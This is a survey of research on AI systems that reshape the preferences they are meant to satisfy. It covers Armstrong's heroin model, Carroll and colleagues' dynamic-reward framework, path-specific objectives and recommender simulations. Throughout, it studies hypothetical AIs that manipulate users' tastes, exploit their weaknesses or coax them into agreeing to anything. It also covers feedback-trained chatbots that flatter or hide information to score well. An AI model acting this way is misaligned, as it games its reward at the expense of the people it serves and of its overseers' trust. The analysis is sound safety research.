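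Armstrong's remedy is to have the AI search fewer worlds. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. An AI that looks at 10^101 worlds at random will almost certainly find an acceptable one, and has about a one in 10^19 chance of finding a siren or marketing world. He also suggests choosing among the outcomes of 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million worlds. In reply to a suggestion, he agreed that taking the first acceptable world would work better than his random search.

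A critic replied that this does not show that a stronger search does harm. Among worlds that all pass a basic test, looking good might be unrelated to being good, and then the best-looking world would on average be as good as one picked at random. Armstrong's conclusion also assumes that, beyond some point, a world can look better only by becoming worse in other ways. Another commenter found this plausible because a world gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while fooling people stays about as easy. The assumption seems reasonable for an AI that can put unlimited effort into appearances, but neither of them proved it.

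### Hard to infer, or not there at all?

Commenters on Steiner's first post accepted many of the difficulties but doubted his conclusion. One argued that his list of five choices shows only that a person's preferences are hard to find or define, not that no good description of the person's goals exists. The commenter added that Goodhart's law applies even if true values exist, so abandoning the idea of them does not make the problem easier and may make it worse.

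A later critic similarly objected that Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is about an AI that has only behaviour to go on, whereas a real AI could also use facts about evolution and the brain. Mindermann and Armstrong had considered evolution. Some apparent biases might turn out to be sensible ways of saving effort in the environment where humans evolved, but they thought this would be extremely hard to work out in practice, and people's goals are not the same as evolution's. The brain seems more promising. A scan might show that Ana does not have a planner that ignores everything she wants. But it would probably show both her craving in the bar and her resolve in the morning, and someone would still have to decide which of these is what she wants. Steiner thinks that even complete knowledge of his brain could leave room for different answers. The theorem does not establish this, because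 it covers only inference from behaviour.

Another commenter wrote that people obviously value things, that what they value obviously depends on their circumstances, and that neither fact should stop anyone. Steiner agreed that people have values in the ordinary sense. He denies that they have a single utility function and that any departure from it is bad. He hopes an AI can end up somewhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values that people could reasonably attribute to a person.

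The later critic thought that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them, and so no alignment problem to solve. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. There may be no fact about exactly where a beach ends, but a person standing in the town square is not on it. Similarly, every reasonable model of Ana would imply that she does not want the AI to burn down her flat. But the reader's proposal is most attractive for places where reasonable models are more likely to differ.

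A commenter raised a more practical objection under Steiner's last post. Steiner had written there that he would not trust his own judgement of weird situations, certainly not ones selected because his judgement of them would be weird. He would want an AI he trusted to look at them and decide to avoid them. The commenter agreed that cases selected this way are very problematic, but answered that "sometimes every option is out-of-distribution", meaning every option is unlike the situations the AI learned from. The future will differ from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies, so an AI can't always stay where the models agree. Steiner's caution is less helpful in unfamiliar situations that nobody chose for their strangeness.

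Caution also has a drawback in ordinary cases. In the case where Ana drinks, an AI that uses the lower of its two estimates for each place would compare a 3 for Town with a 0 for the clinic and leave her above the bar. Steiner could answer that people have plenty of experience with clinics, and that Ana might want the AI to act on what she prefers in the morning. But then the decision would depend on that meta-preference, which the AI would have to infer from Ana, whose preferences conflict.

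### Goodhart's law without a true utility function

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), shows that it can make sense to call an AI's target a proxy for what people value even if there is no unique true utility function behind it. The paper starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several valuable features, resources are limited, and the proxy includes only some of the features. Maximising the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because reducing an omitted feature frees resources for those the proxy includes.

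In Neth's example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. They are worse off if they started with 3 of each, but slightly better off if they started with 2 of each, so maximising a proxy doesn't always leave people worse off.

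Neth identifies two conditions under which maximising a proxy goes wrong. If every best world contains more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy leaves out, maximising the proxy can't produce a best world. The first condition requires only that some worlds are best, and the rest need not be scored or even ranked. If the present world contains more than the minimum of such a feature, and every world with only the minimum would be worse than the present one, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The second condition requires an ordering of worlds from better to worse, which may be incomplete.

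These conditions could hold even if Steiner is right about people. Ana can think that a life with no company would be worse than the one she has without having a utility function. If every reasonable model of her includes that preference, an AI that maximises her comfort and ignores company will go wrong according to all of them. But after a month of the feed she might no longer think this, and then Neth's ordering would depend on whether she supplied it before or after that month.

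Neth also argues that coherence is a weak safeguard, since an AI could have perfectly coherent preferences and still kill everyone. A more promising remedy is to maximise a proxy only until things start to get worse, then look for a better one, though Neth warns that it is often hard to tell when this has happened. In Ana's case, someone would have to notice that the feed was harming her, even though after the first month she would say that life had never been better.

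## The view that the AI would change the preference it is meant to satisfy

An AI scored on Ana's satisfaction does well if it gets her to the point where she says life has never been better. Suppose instead that its makers score it on how many people live in the place they like best. If a man wants to live by the sea, the AI could find him a flat there. Even if it understood him correctly, it could also show him storms and damp walls until he preferred the flat he already has. Changing his preference would cost less than moving him and raise the score just as much.

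Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. They credit this argument partly to a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who is one of the paper's co-authors. In their example, a woman named Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her first request and supports her bad diet, and Alice ends up truly satisfied.

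Economists often take what people choose, or will pay for, as a guide to what benefits them, which lets economists avoid judging how anyone should live. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that this approach relies on assumptions that become fragile when AI systems shape the preferences they observe.

### Armstrong's heroin model

One defence is to treat a person's true preferences as a fact that the AI cannot alter, and have the AI learn that fact. In *Heroin model* (2016), Armstrong describes an AI built this way that still causes the harm.

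The AI can either force heroin on a person (F, in Armstrong's notation) or not (~F). The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking out heroin (a++) to strongly avoiding it (a−−). These responses matter only as evidence of what the person wants. A person who has had heroin forced on them will desperately seek it, so F leads to a++, while a person left alone will moderately avoid it, so ~F leads to a−.

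The AI considers 25 utility functions that the person might have. Five are simple, such as U(−), a mild preference for avoiding heroin. The other 20 are compound. For example, a person with U(++,−) strongly prefers heroin if the AI has forced it on them, and mildly prefers to avoid it if the AI hasn't. This is a single function, and nothing the AI does can change it.

| What the person wants | Score if the AI forces heroin | Score if it does not |
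|---|---|---|
| U(−−): strongly prefers to avoid it | −2 | 2 |
| U(−): mildly prefers to avoid it | −1 | 1 |
| U(++): strongly prefers it | 2 | −2 |
| U(++,−): depends on whether the AI has forced it | 2 | 1 |

At first the AI knows little about people except that they tend to think heroin is bad. It gives U(−−) and U(−) a probability of 0.45 each. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to U(++), forcing heroin on the person would have an expected score of 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, while leaving them alone would score 1.15, so the AI leaves them alone.

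Now suppose the AI learns exactly how people behave before it acts. It assumes people are rational, so it takes their behaviour to show what they want. Only U(++,−) fits a person who would seek heroin after F and avoid it after ~F. Under that function, forcing heroin scores 2 and not forcing it scores 1, so the AI forces it.

Ana's ratings can lead an AI to the same mistake. It could conclude that she has always had one unchanging preference, under which the Retreat rates a 9 if she has settled there and Town rates a 6 if she has stayed. It would then move her and not think it had changed what she wants.

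Armstrong blames the assumption that the person is rational. He thinks forced heroin overwrites what people want. They would then seek more of it whatever they had wanted before, so the AI could not infer their earlier wants from this behaviour. But the AI can't discover that heroin has this effect just by watching, because any behaviour fits a rational person with sufficiently complicated wants. Mindermann and Armstrong later formalized this problem as a theorem. In the heroin model, the AI behaved well while it was ignorant but badly once it could predict people perfectly.

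More information about users also led to worse results for them in a simulation by Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. A recommender picks one video a day from a thousand and is rewarded if the user watches it to the end. Each user is described by five numbers for what they enjoy and five for how well tricks such as cliffhangers work on them. One recommender started with information only about what its users enjoyed, and served them less and less well as it learned their weaknesses. Another had all the information from the start and got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but each day left them about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. A third always chose the video the user would like best. Users finished only about 46% of those videos, but were about 3 points better off. The figures depend on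 the value that Gorman and Armstrong assigned to the user's other activities. Nobody's preferences change in this simulation, so an AI can exploit a person's weaknesses without changing what they want.

### What the heroin model leaves open

A commenter on *Heroin model* objected that the AI's choice in the second case depends on an arbitrary number. If the compound function's score for forced heroin were lowered by 1,000 points, from 2 to −998, the person would behave the same way, because they never get to choose whether the AI forces heroin on them. Their behaviour therefore fits both scores equally well, but an AI that acted on the lower score would leave them alone.

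Armstrong replied that the model came from a setting where the AI estimates the size of a reward from how hard people pursue it, so desperately seeking heroin counts as evidence of a large reward. The commenter asked why the desperation wasn't evidence that going without heroin feels terrible, and Armstrong agreed that this was a good point. The commenter also noted that heroin might make people harder to satisfy, since addicts could demand twice as much as the AI can supply, and that the AI might still give them heroin.

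These objections seem right, and they limit what the model can show. An AI of this kind could force heroin on someone, but whether it would depends on how its makers compare the person's scores on and off heroin. Comparing Ana's later 9 with her earlier 6 raises the same difficulty. The model is still a reason to doubt that defining the person's preferences as unchangeable will make the AI safe, because watching the person can't correct a bad comparison.

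### A person who agrees to anything

Armstrong thought heroin was only a first step. Once a person is addicted, the AI could ask them to confirm that some function r is their true reward function, and promise more heroin if they say yes. It could then conclude that they want r, whatever r is. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would have a flaw.

Armstrong describes the general problem in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. Suppose the instruction to satisfy human preferences amounts to "maximise u if the human agrees to maximise u", for every possible utility function u. The AI then does best if the human agrees to whichever function the AI can most easily raise to a high value.

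He looked for a way to detect such an AI. Suppose it can make Ana a devoted singer who reaches 8 on the singing scale, or a devoted viewer who reaches 9 on the viewing scale. It will make her a viewer. If its programmers double every number on the singing scale, she would reach 16 as a singer, so the AI will make her a singer instead. An AI that couldn't change what she wanted would ignore the doubling and satisfy whichever preference she already had. So if a change of scale alters what the AI turns people into, it is changing the preferences it is meant to satisfy.

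The test fails if the AI can turn Ana into someone who agrees to anything it suggests, because it can then suggest whatever scores highest on either scale. Many versions of the instruction would lead an AI to do this to her, so changing the scale would not expose it.

An AI can gain in these ways only if it is still learning what people want while it acts on them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn their reward function while pursuing it. Gorman and Armstrong cite it as showing that such systems have an incentive to manipulate what they learn. Several objectives are meant to remove this incentive, including one that finishes the learning first and then keeps the result fixed, but they have problems of their own.

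### A model in which preferences can change

The usual model of an AI that makes a series of choices is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A policy tells the AI what to do in each state, and the best policy earns the most expected reward in total. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

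- S, the possible states of the world, such as Ana living in Town
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ, which include anything that affects their ratings, such as tastes, beliefs and moods
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, the probability that an action leads from one state of the world and of the person to another
- R_θ, a reward function for each θ

A person in one cognitive state can rate what happens to them in another. Ana, with her town tastes, can rate a year spent happily in front of the feed, and after a month of the feed she can rate her old life. Carroll and colleagues object to the seemingly simpler approach of counting her tastes as part of the world and using one reward function for everything. They argue that it either leaves open which of her ratings to use or assumes, without argument, that each moment should be judged by the tastes she has at that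 moment.

A policy π is best according to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over the planning horizon H, the number of steps the AI plans ahead. With her town tastes, Ana rates a year in Town at 72 and a year in the Retreat at 24. With her later tastes, she rates Town at 36 and the Retreat at 108. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so her case is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which ratings count.

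Bob's case is ambiguous too. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories, he believes them one step later, and if it does nothing at any step, he returns to his natural state.

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

The natural Bob never wants to see the theories and the believing Bob always wants to see them, even if their beliefs were to change.

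### Scoring each moment by the preferences of that moment

One way to resolve the ambiguity is real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. The AI maximises the expected sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) over the H steps. This is attractive because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system towards whatever earns reward over time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained this way come close to using real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences when they click.

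For Bob, two steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 = 0, while two steps of nothing score 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. So an AI that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a believer and keep him one.

Ana's year works out similarly. If she stays in Town, she rates all 12 months at 6, for a total of 72. If she moves, she rates the first month at 2 and the other 11 at 9, for a total of 2 + 11 × 9 = 101. Moving her lowers the AI's score by four points in the first month and raises it by three in every month after that. Staying gives the higher total over two months, 12 to 11, but moving gives the higher total over three, 20 to 18, and over any longer period.

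Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. The AI need not be trying to change anyone. Rewarding it only for acting at random would also create an influence incentive if its random actions happened to change what people want.

Their Theorem 1 says when real-time reward will create one. It covers finite cases in which the person has two possible sets of preferences, an original θ₀ and a changed θ₁. Nothing happens by chance, a single kind of action in a state the AI can reach makes the change, and the change is permanent. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step, over an endless future, if the AI follows policy π from state s and the person starts with preferences θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s′ the state just after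 the change, and Π₀ the set of policies that never make the change. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all π₀ in Π₀ and ε is a positive number. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for any sufficiently long planning horizon. In words, if the person would rate their life higher on average after the change than under the best policy that leaves their preferences alone, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change them.

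The proof resembles the calculation for Ana. The AI may lose a lot while bringing about the change, but it takes that loss only once and gets at least part of the gain at every later step. If Ana's new tastes are permanent, the theorem covers her, with a long-run gain of 9 − 6 = 3. It doesn't cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state when the AI stops, although the AI changes his tastes too.

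Someone could accept all of this and still think that the AI should move Ana if she really would enjoy those 11 months at 9. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes ratings from different selves share a scale, and that adding up moments is the right way to judge a life, both of which philosophers dispute. A defender might say that if Ana minded the move enough, she would have given the first month a lower rating. But to stop the AI from moving her for a year, she would have to rate that month below −27. If she lowered her rating for that reason, her later self could raise the 9s, and neither self would have a reason to stop adjusting her ratings.

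They also describe a person whom real-time reward would have the AI influence even though all of that person's selves object.

| | The AI does nothing | The AI influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Before influence | 5 | 0 |
| After influence | 25 | 20 |

In both states, the person would rather the AI did nothing. But influencing them moves them to the lower row for the next step, where every action scores 20 points more, and doing nothing returns them to the upper row. Doing nothing for ten steps scores 50, while influencing the person at every step but the last scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Someone who thinks that only the total of good moments matters could accept this result as well. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect a judgement that all the person's selves share, and anyone who agrees with them has to give up real-time reward as a general rule.

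### Scoring everything by the final preferences

Final reward scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with. In symbols, R_θH replaces R_θt in the sum. The argument for it is that people often judge things better in hindsight. If Ana stays in Town for the year, she looks back and scores each of the 12 months 6, for a total of 72. If she moves, she looks back with her new tastes and scores every month 9, even the first, which she hated at the time, for a total of 12 × 9 = 108.

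This gives the AI more reason to change people than real-time reward does, because changing Ana no longer lowers its reward. It would move her even if it were planning only one month ahead, since she would look back on that month as a 9 instead of a 6. It would also convert Bob if it were planning only one step ahead, because converting him scores 100 instead of 10.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them, resembles final reward. Unless the trainers take precautions, the chatbot may do better by flattering the people who compare its answers, sounding authoritative or hiding information than by giving a better answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems behave this way.

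### How far ahead the AI plans

Under real-time reward, changing Ana raises the AI's score only after a delay, so a simple remedy is to stop the AI from planning so far ahead. The extreme version is myopic reward, under which the AI chooses each action only for its immediate score. For Ana, this has much the same effect as using her present ranking of places, and the AI leaves her wherever it finds her.

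An AI with a shorter planning horizon can't discover kinds of influence that take longer to carry out, and it has less time to make up for any reward it gives up by using quicker ones. But it also doesn't account for harm that comes later. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and the user then rates them lower. A recommender with a short horizon shows clickbait whenever the user still trusts it, while one that plans further ahead sticks to news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted.

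Ana may have no safe horizon. Suppose the AI can also send her to a festival, which she would rate 8 for the first month. After that she would be so jaded that she would rate every place 5. The AI has to pick one place for the whole period it plans for. Over one month the festival totals 8 and Town 6, and over two months the festival totals 13 and Town 12. Over three months both total 18, but the Retreat totals 20. So the AI sends her to the festival if it plans for one or two months and to the Retreat if it plans for longer, and it never leaves her in Town.

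A myopic AI, which considers only this evening, might also move her to the feed in the half-hour steps that von Weizsäcker's theory counts as improvements. She would enjoy each step when it came, so this could happen without anyone having planned the whole sequence.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses one video at a time, but each prediction covers everything the user will watch afterwards. Its operators repeatedly collect data on how users respond, retrain the system and release it again. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process leads to the policy that a system planning for the whole session would have chosen. They add that real predictions are often poor and users keep changing, so nobody knows how close real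 recommenders come to that policy.

### Influence that people want

Showing that an AI would change what people want is not enough to show that it would harm them. A teacher or therapist has arguably failed if people leave wanting only what they wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be the main reason for building an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions already shape preferences on purpose. Moral education tries to make children care about fairness, and public health campaigns try to make smokers want to stop. Bioethicists distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness.

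Carroll and colleagues answer this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she has more energy and rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, and so is the rule for how the AI's actions change the person. A commenter on *Heroin model* had similarly replaced the heroin with a sock. The AI gives someone a single sock, and the person goes looking for another, which seems quite acceptable.

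A rule based only on the numbers has to treat Diana and Bob alike, and both versions of Ana alike. Under real-time reward, the AI moves Ana to the clinic if she drinks, but it also moves her to the feed if she sings. Under myopic reward, it leaves her where she is in both cases, which helps her only if she sings.

Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument depends partly on what the numbers leave out, but they doubt that anyone could get people to express everything relevant as ratings. In one simple case, a designer can pick whichever rule gives the right answer. But a social media feed affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and its designers would need one rule for all of them.

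*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* proposes looking at a person's situation as well as at whether they get what they seem to want. Its criteria include whether they have real options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. The feed does badly by these standards, since Ana can't sit through a dinner after a month of it. The clinic does better if she can walk out, but she may not be able to in the version where she protests the whole way there.

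## The view that only preferences the AI has not influenced should count

The AI benefits from moving Ana to the Retreat only because its makers count the 9s she gives afterwards. They could refuse to count them, on the grounds that the AI produced the tastes behind them. A court may throw out a will for a similar reason, if the dead man's nurse spent his last year influencing what he put in it. The court can then use an earlier will. It is less obvious what an AI should use in place of Ana's new tastes, because her old ones might have changed without its influence.

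### The preferences she started with

The simplest choice is the set of preferences the person has when the AI starts work. In the DR-MDP, the model of changing preferences that Carroll and colleagues use, the AI then maximises the expected sum of

R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

over the H steps, where θ₀ is the person's initial cognitive state. With her town tastes, Ana rates a year in Town at 72 and a year in the Retreat at 24, so the AI leaves her in Town. Her later 9s never enter the sum, so planning further ahead gives the AI no reason to move her.

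Developers may come close to this rule when they learn a model of what someone wants and then train a system to maximise it over long interactions. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a user who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

If Ana had started in the Retreat, the AI would have kept her there, by a score of 108 to 36. An AI that went by her present ranking would do the same, but the two would act differently if she changed her mind. Suppose Ana starts in front of the feed, spends a few weeks at her sister's and gets her old tastes back. An AI that goes by her present ranking now leaves her in Town. An AI that goes by her initial preferences still scores Town at 3 and the feed at 9, so it takes her back to the feed. It would have scored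 higher by preventing the visit.

Carroll and colleagues show that this view can lead an AI to interfere in trivial choices. In their example, a cooking video game, a person and a robot put onions in pots and deliver soup. The player cares about the score and, at first, about delivering plates, but comes to enjoy whatever they do. While crossing the kitchen, the player could help the team by dropping an onion into a pot with almost no extra effort. The robot blocks the way because a player who learned to like onions would deliver fewer plates.

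They call this reward lock-in. Asking people again every few months won't necessarily fix it, because the AI may have spent those months keeping them from changing.

### The would-be poet

An AI that follows someone's initial preferences may also change them, even though it is not rewarded for changing them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, their name for Parfit's would-be poet. Derek wants to be a poet even if it would not make him happy, but once he is one, he would rate every further step of that life at −10. By his initial preferences, the best policy is to get him writing poetry and keep him at it, however much he comes to hate it.

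Derek's preferences change here because the life he wanted changes people, not because the AI is trying to change them. The rule that sent Ana to the feed, which scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, would not have interfered with Derek.

Someone could defend the AI by pointing out that Derek got what he wanted. He had put poetry above happiness, and many people who make that choice aren't obviously mistaken. But the defence gets weaker the longer he spends asking to stop. Carroll and colleagues note that the AI would act the same way however miserable he later became.

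In another of their examples, which they admit is implausible, the goal is modest. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. Charlie originally rated drinking two units a day at 0, the best possible score, but once he is anxious he rates it at −5.

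### The preferences she would have had anyway

Scoring by initial preferences also ignores changes that have nothing to do with the AI. To allow for these, Carroll and colleagues consider scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step if the AI had followed an inaction policy, π_noop, and always done nothing. The score for step t is

Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1),

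so each set of preferences counts in proportion to how likely the person would have been to hold it by then.

In the original case, Ana's tastes stay the same if the AI leaves her in Town, so the AI again keeps her there. Suppose instead that she is getting tired of Town, and that after six months there she would have the tastes the Retreat gives people, without ever having gone to the Retreat.

| | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under inaction | Scored by preferences at each moment |
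|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Town | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Move at once | 24 | 66 | 101 |
| Move after six months | 48 | 90 | 90 |

An AI that goes by her initial preferences keeps her in Town for six months that she rates at 3. An AI that goes by her preferences at each moment moves her immediately, which changes her tastes five months early. Only the AI that goes by her preferences under inaction waits until her tastes have changed and then moves her, which seems the most considerate of the three approaches.

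An AI that counts only preferences it has not influenced does nothing to help the Ana who drinks, if she would have gone on drinking without it. Carroll and colleagues object that such an AI does not help people become better than they would have been. It also adopts whatever preferences they would have developed without it. If a company would have got Ana hooked on the feed in July, the AI starts scoring by a feed-watcher's tastes that month.

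It also doesn't stop the AI from changing people. Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing, so the AI still turns him into an unhappy poet. In the clickbait example, the AI keeps scoring each item as the user would have rated it before losing trust in the recommendations, so it keeps showing clickbait after the user has stopped believing any of it.

### Forbidding the change

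A stricter rule considers only policies under which the person's preferences evolve exactly as they would have under inaction:

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

where ξ^θ is the whole sequence of cognitive states the person goes through. Among those policies, the AI picks the one with the highest total by the preferences of each moment. It leaves Derek alone and keeps Ana in Town. If her tastes would have changed after six months anyway, it may not move her at once, since that would change them too early, but it can move her after six months and get the 90.

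But the rule also forbids too many other things. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods, so an AI that tells Ana that rehearsal has moved to Thursday changes her cognitive state in a way that affects how she would rate a Wednesday evening. Carroll and colleagues found that in most of their examples the rule permitted only inaction. Designers could exempt trivial changes, but the formula doesn't help them decide which changes are trivial.

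### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that permits influence when nobody could object to it. A policy passes if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total according to θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by some of the person's preferences and worse by none. They call the combination ParetoUD, the last two letters standing for unambiguous desirability. They see it as a generalisation of a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would accept a nudge if the person judges it beneficial both before and after.

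By Ana's town tastes, even one month in the Retreat is four points worse than a month in Town, so the AI has to leave her in Town. It would also have to leave her there if the Retreat were the clinic, because the Ana who drinks has a veto too. If a month in the Retreat had scored 7 by her town tastes, both selves would favour the move, by 84 to 72 on her town tastes and 108 to 36 on her Retreat tastes, so the AI could move her.

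The rule never compares one self's ratings with another's, which is an advantage but also limits what it can decide. Taylor, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Whichever career Taylor enters, Taylor will prefer it to the other, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The rule allows the AI to push Taylor into either career but doesn't determine which.

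The rule seems to get the wrong answer as AI systems become more powerful. Any set of preferences the AI could bring about can block a move, whether or not anyone intends to bring it about. If the AI gained the power to make the Ana who rates the Retreat at 7 love Town and hate the Retreat, those preferences could block the move, even though she does not have them and nobody wants to give them to her.

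The rule can also be too permissive. In the water example, it lets the AI make Charlie anxious because all his possible selves prefer that he drink two units rather than one. Each self subtracts the same amount for worry whatever the AI does, so the anxiety never counts against the plan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can only indirectly express preferences about being influenced. They suggest letting a person rate the change from one cognitive state to another.

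In most disputed cases, though, the rule only allows the AI to do nothing. Supporters of the rule think this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. That seems a fair question to ask about a feed, but it is a less satisfying answer for a clinic.

### Cutting the path through her tastes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reach nearly the same idea by looking at how an action leads to reward. They call a part of the world, such as people's preferences or political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. They try to remove an AI's incentive to encourage any particular preferences, so that they don't have to specify which ones it should encourage.

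They draw a diagram with an arrow from the AI's action to each thing it affects, and from those things to the reward. For a single decision, the diagram allows an incentive to control Ana's tastes exactly when some chain of arrows runs from the action through her tastes to the reward. Their path-specific objective cuts the arrows into her tastes. The AI evaluates an action a by the reward it would get if it took a while her tastes followed the course they would have taken under some default action ā. In symbols, it maximises the expected value of

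U(a, Z_ā),

where Z is the delicate part of the world.

If ā means leaving Ana in Town, the AI evaluates a move using the real rent and distance from her choir, but with her tastes unchanged, so it does not move her. Designers are scoring by initial preferences if they fix her tastes at a recorded starting value, and by preferences under inaction if they forecast how her tastes would develop under a default policy.

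An AI trained this way gains nothing by changing Ana's tastes or by protecting them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is trying to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in it, and the AI can push them into the river. An ordinary AI pushes them in. An AI with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way.

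They think people would want this in many cases. The result is more troubling in Ana's case. The AI would never have put her in front of the feed to raise its score, but once a company has put her there, it will take her new tastes as given. It will also accept changes it causes by accident, because it bases each new decision on the preferences she has at that point. Over time, many small accidents could change her preferences a great deal.

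A related proposal concerns how the AI learns what Ana wants. Farquhar and colleagues describe the 2020 work on online reward learning by Armstrong, Leike and others as requiring that an AI's actions cannot influence how it learns its reward function. In one version, the reward depends on what would have happened if the AI had not acted. Even if the AI could get Ana to praise the Retreat by asking leading questions, it would then gain nothing by asking them, because only her unprompted answer would count.

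Counting only preferences the AI has not influenced rules out tampering with the evidence for them, but an AI can still do harm without tampering. In Armstrong's heroin model, the AI could not alter the preference it inferred, but it still forced heroin on the person.

Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't measure the quantity the AI is meant to maximise. Observing it directly would require an Ana who lived in the Retreat but had the tastes of an Ana who had stayed in Town, so designers have to simulate her or make further assumptions.

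### Influence that nobody aimed at

Removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if its unintended effects on people are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They think it might hold for political preferences, which have already withstood pressure from many directions, but say it could fail if the article that most interests someone with a particular view of the world also happens to radicalise them. A recommender that picks interesting articles would then radicalise people even with no incentive to do so.

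They tested their method in a recommendation simulation first built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumes that users grow more interested in whatever a recommender shows them, and that they visit more often when they click. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. Under ordinary training, recommenders gradually attract predictable users and make them more predictable.

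The path-specific objective reduced the drift in users' preferences over 2,000 steps but did not stop it, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it showed people the same topics more often. Krueger and his co-authors had tried moving recommenders between groups of users so that a recommender would benefit less from its own influence. In this test, their method reduced drift at first, mainly by slowing learning, but later increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

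So the method worked as intended, and the users still changed. Carroll and colleagues include side effects in their definition of an influence incentive, so such a recommender could still have one. Their definition is more useful for Ana, who loses her evenings to the feed whether or not the system's design rewarded the change.

### Penalising the change

An alternative is to measure directly how much the AI changes people's preferences and count that change against it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a recommender would change its users before its release. They use records of what past recommenders showed people and what those people chose to train a model that estimates a user's preferences at each step, given an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To predict the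 effect of a new recommender, they simulate a user's choice, add it to the user's history, re-estimate the preferences and repeat.

They identify worrying changes in preferences by comparing them with "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change at all, and another is the way preferences would develop naturally. Ideally, natural development would be that of a user who knew about all the available content and had full control over how their preferences changed. No data exists on such a user, so they substitute one who sees random recommendations.

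The penalised recommender scores the items users choose by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations, and it maximises the sum of the three scores. Carroll and colleagues tested it on simulated users, whose preferences are directions on a circle and all start near 130 degrees. These users tend to adopt preferences that the content they expect to see will satisfy. Their choices are more predictable when their preferences lie in either of two regions of the circle, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The model learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

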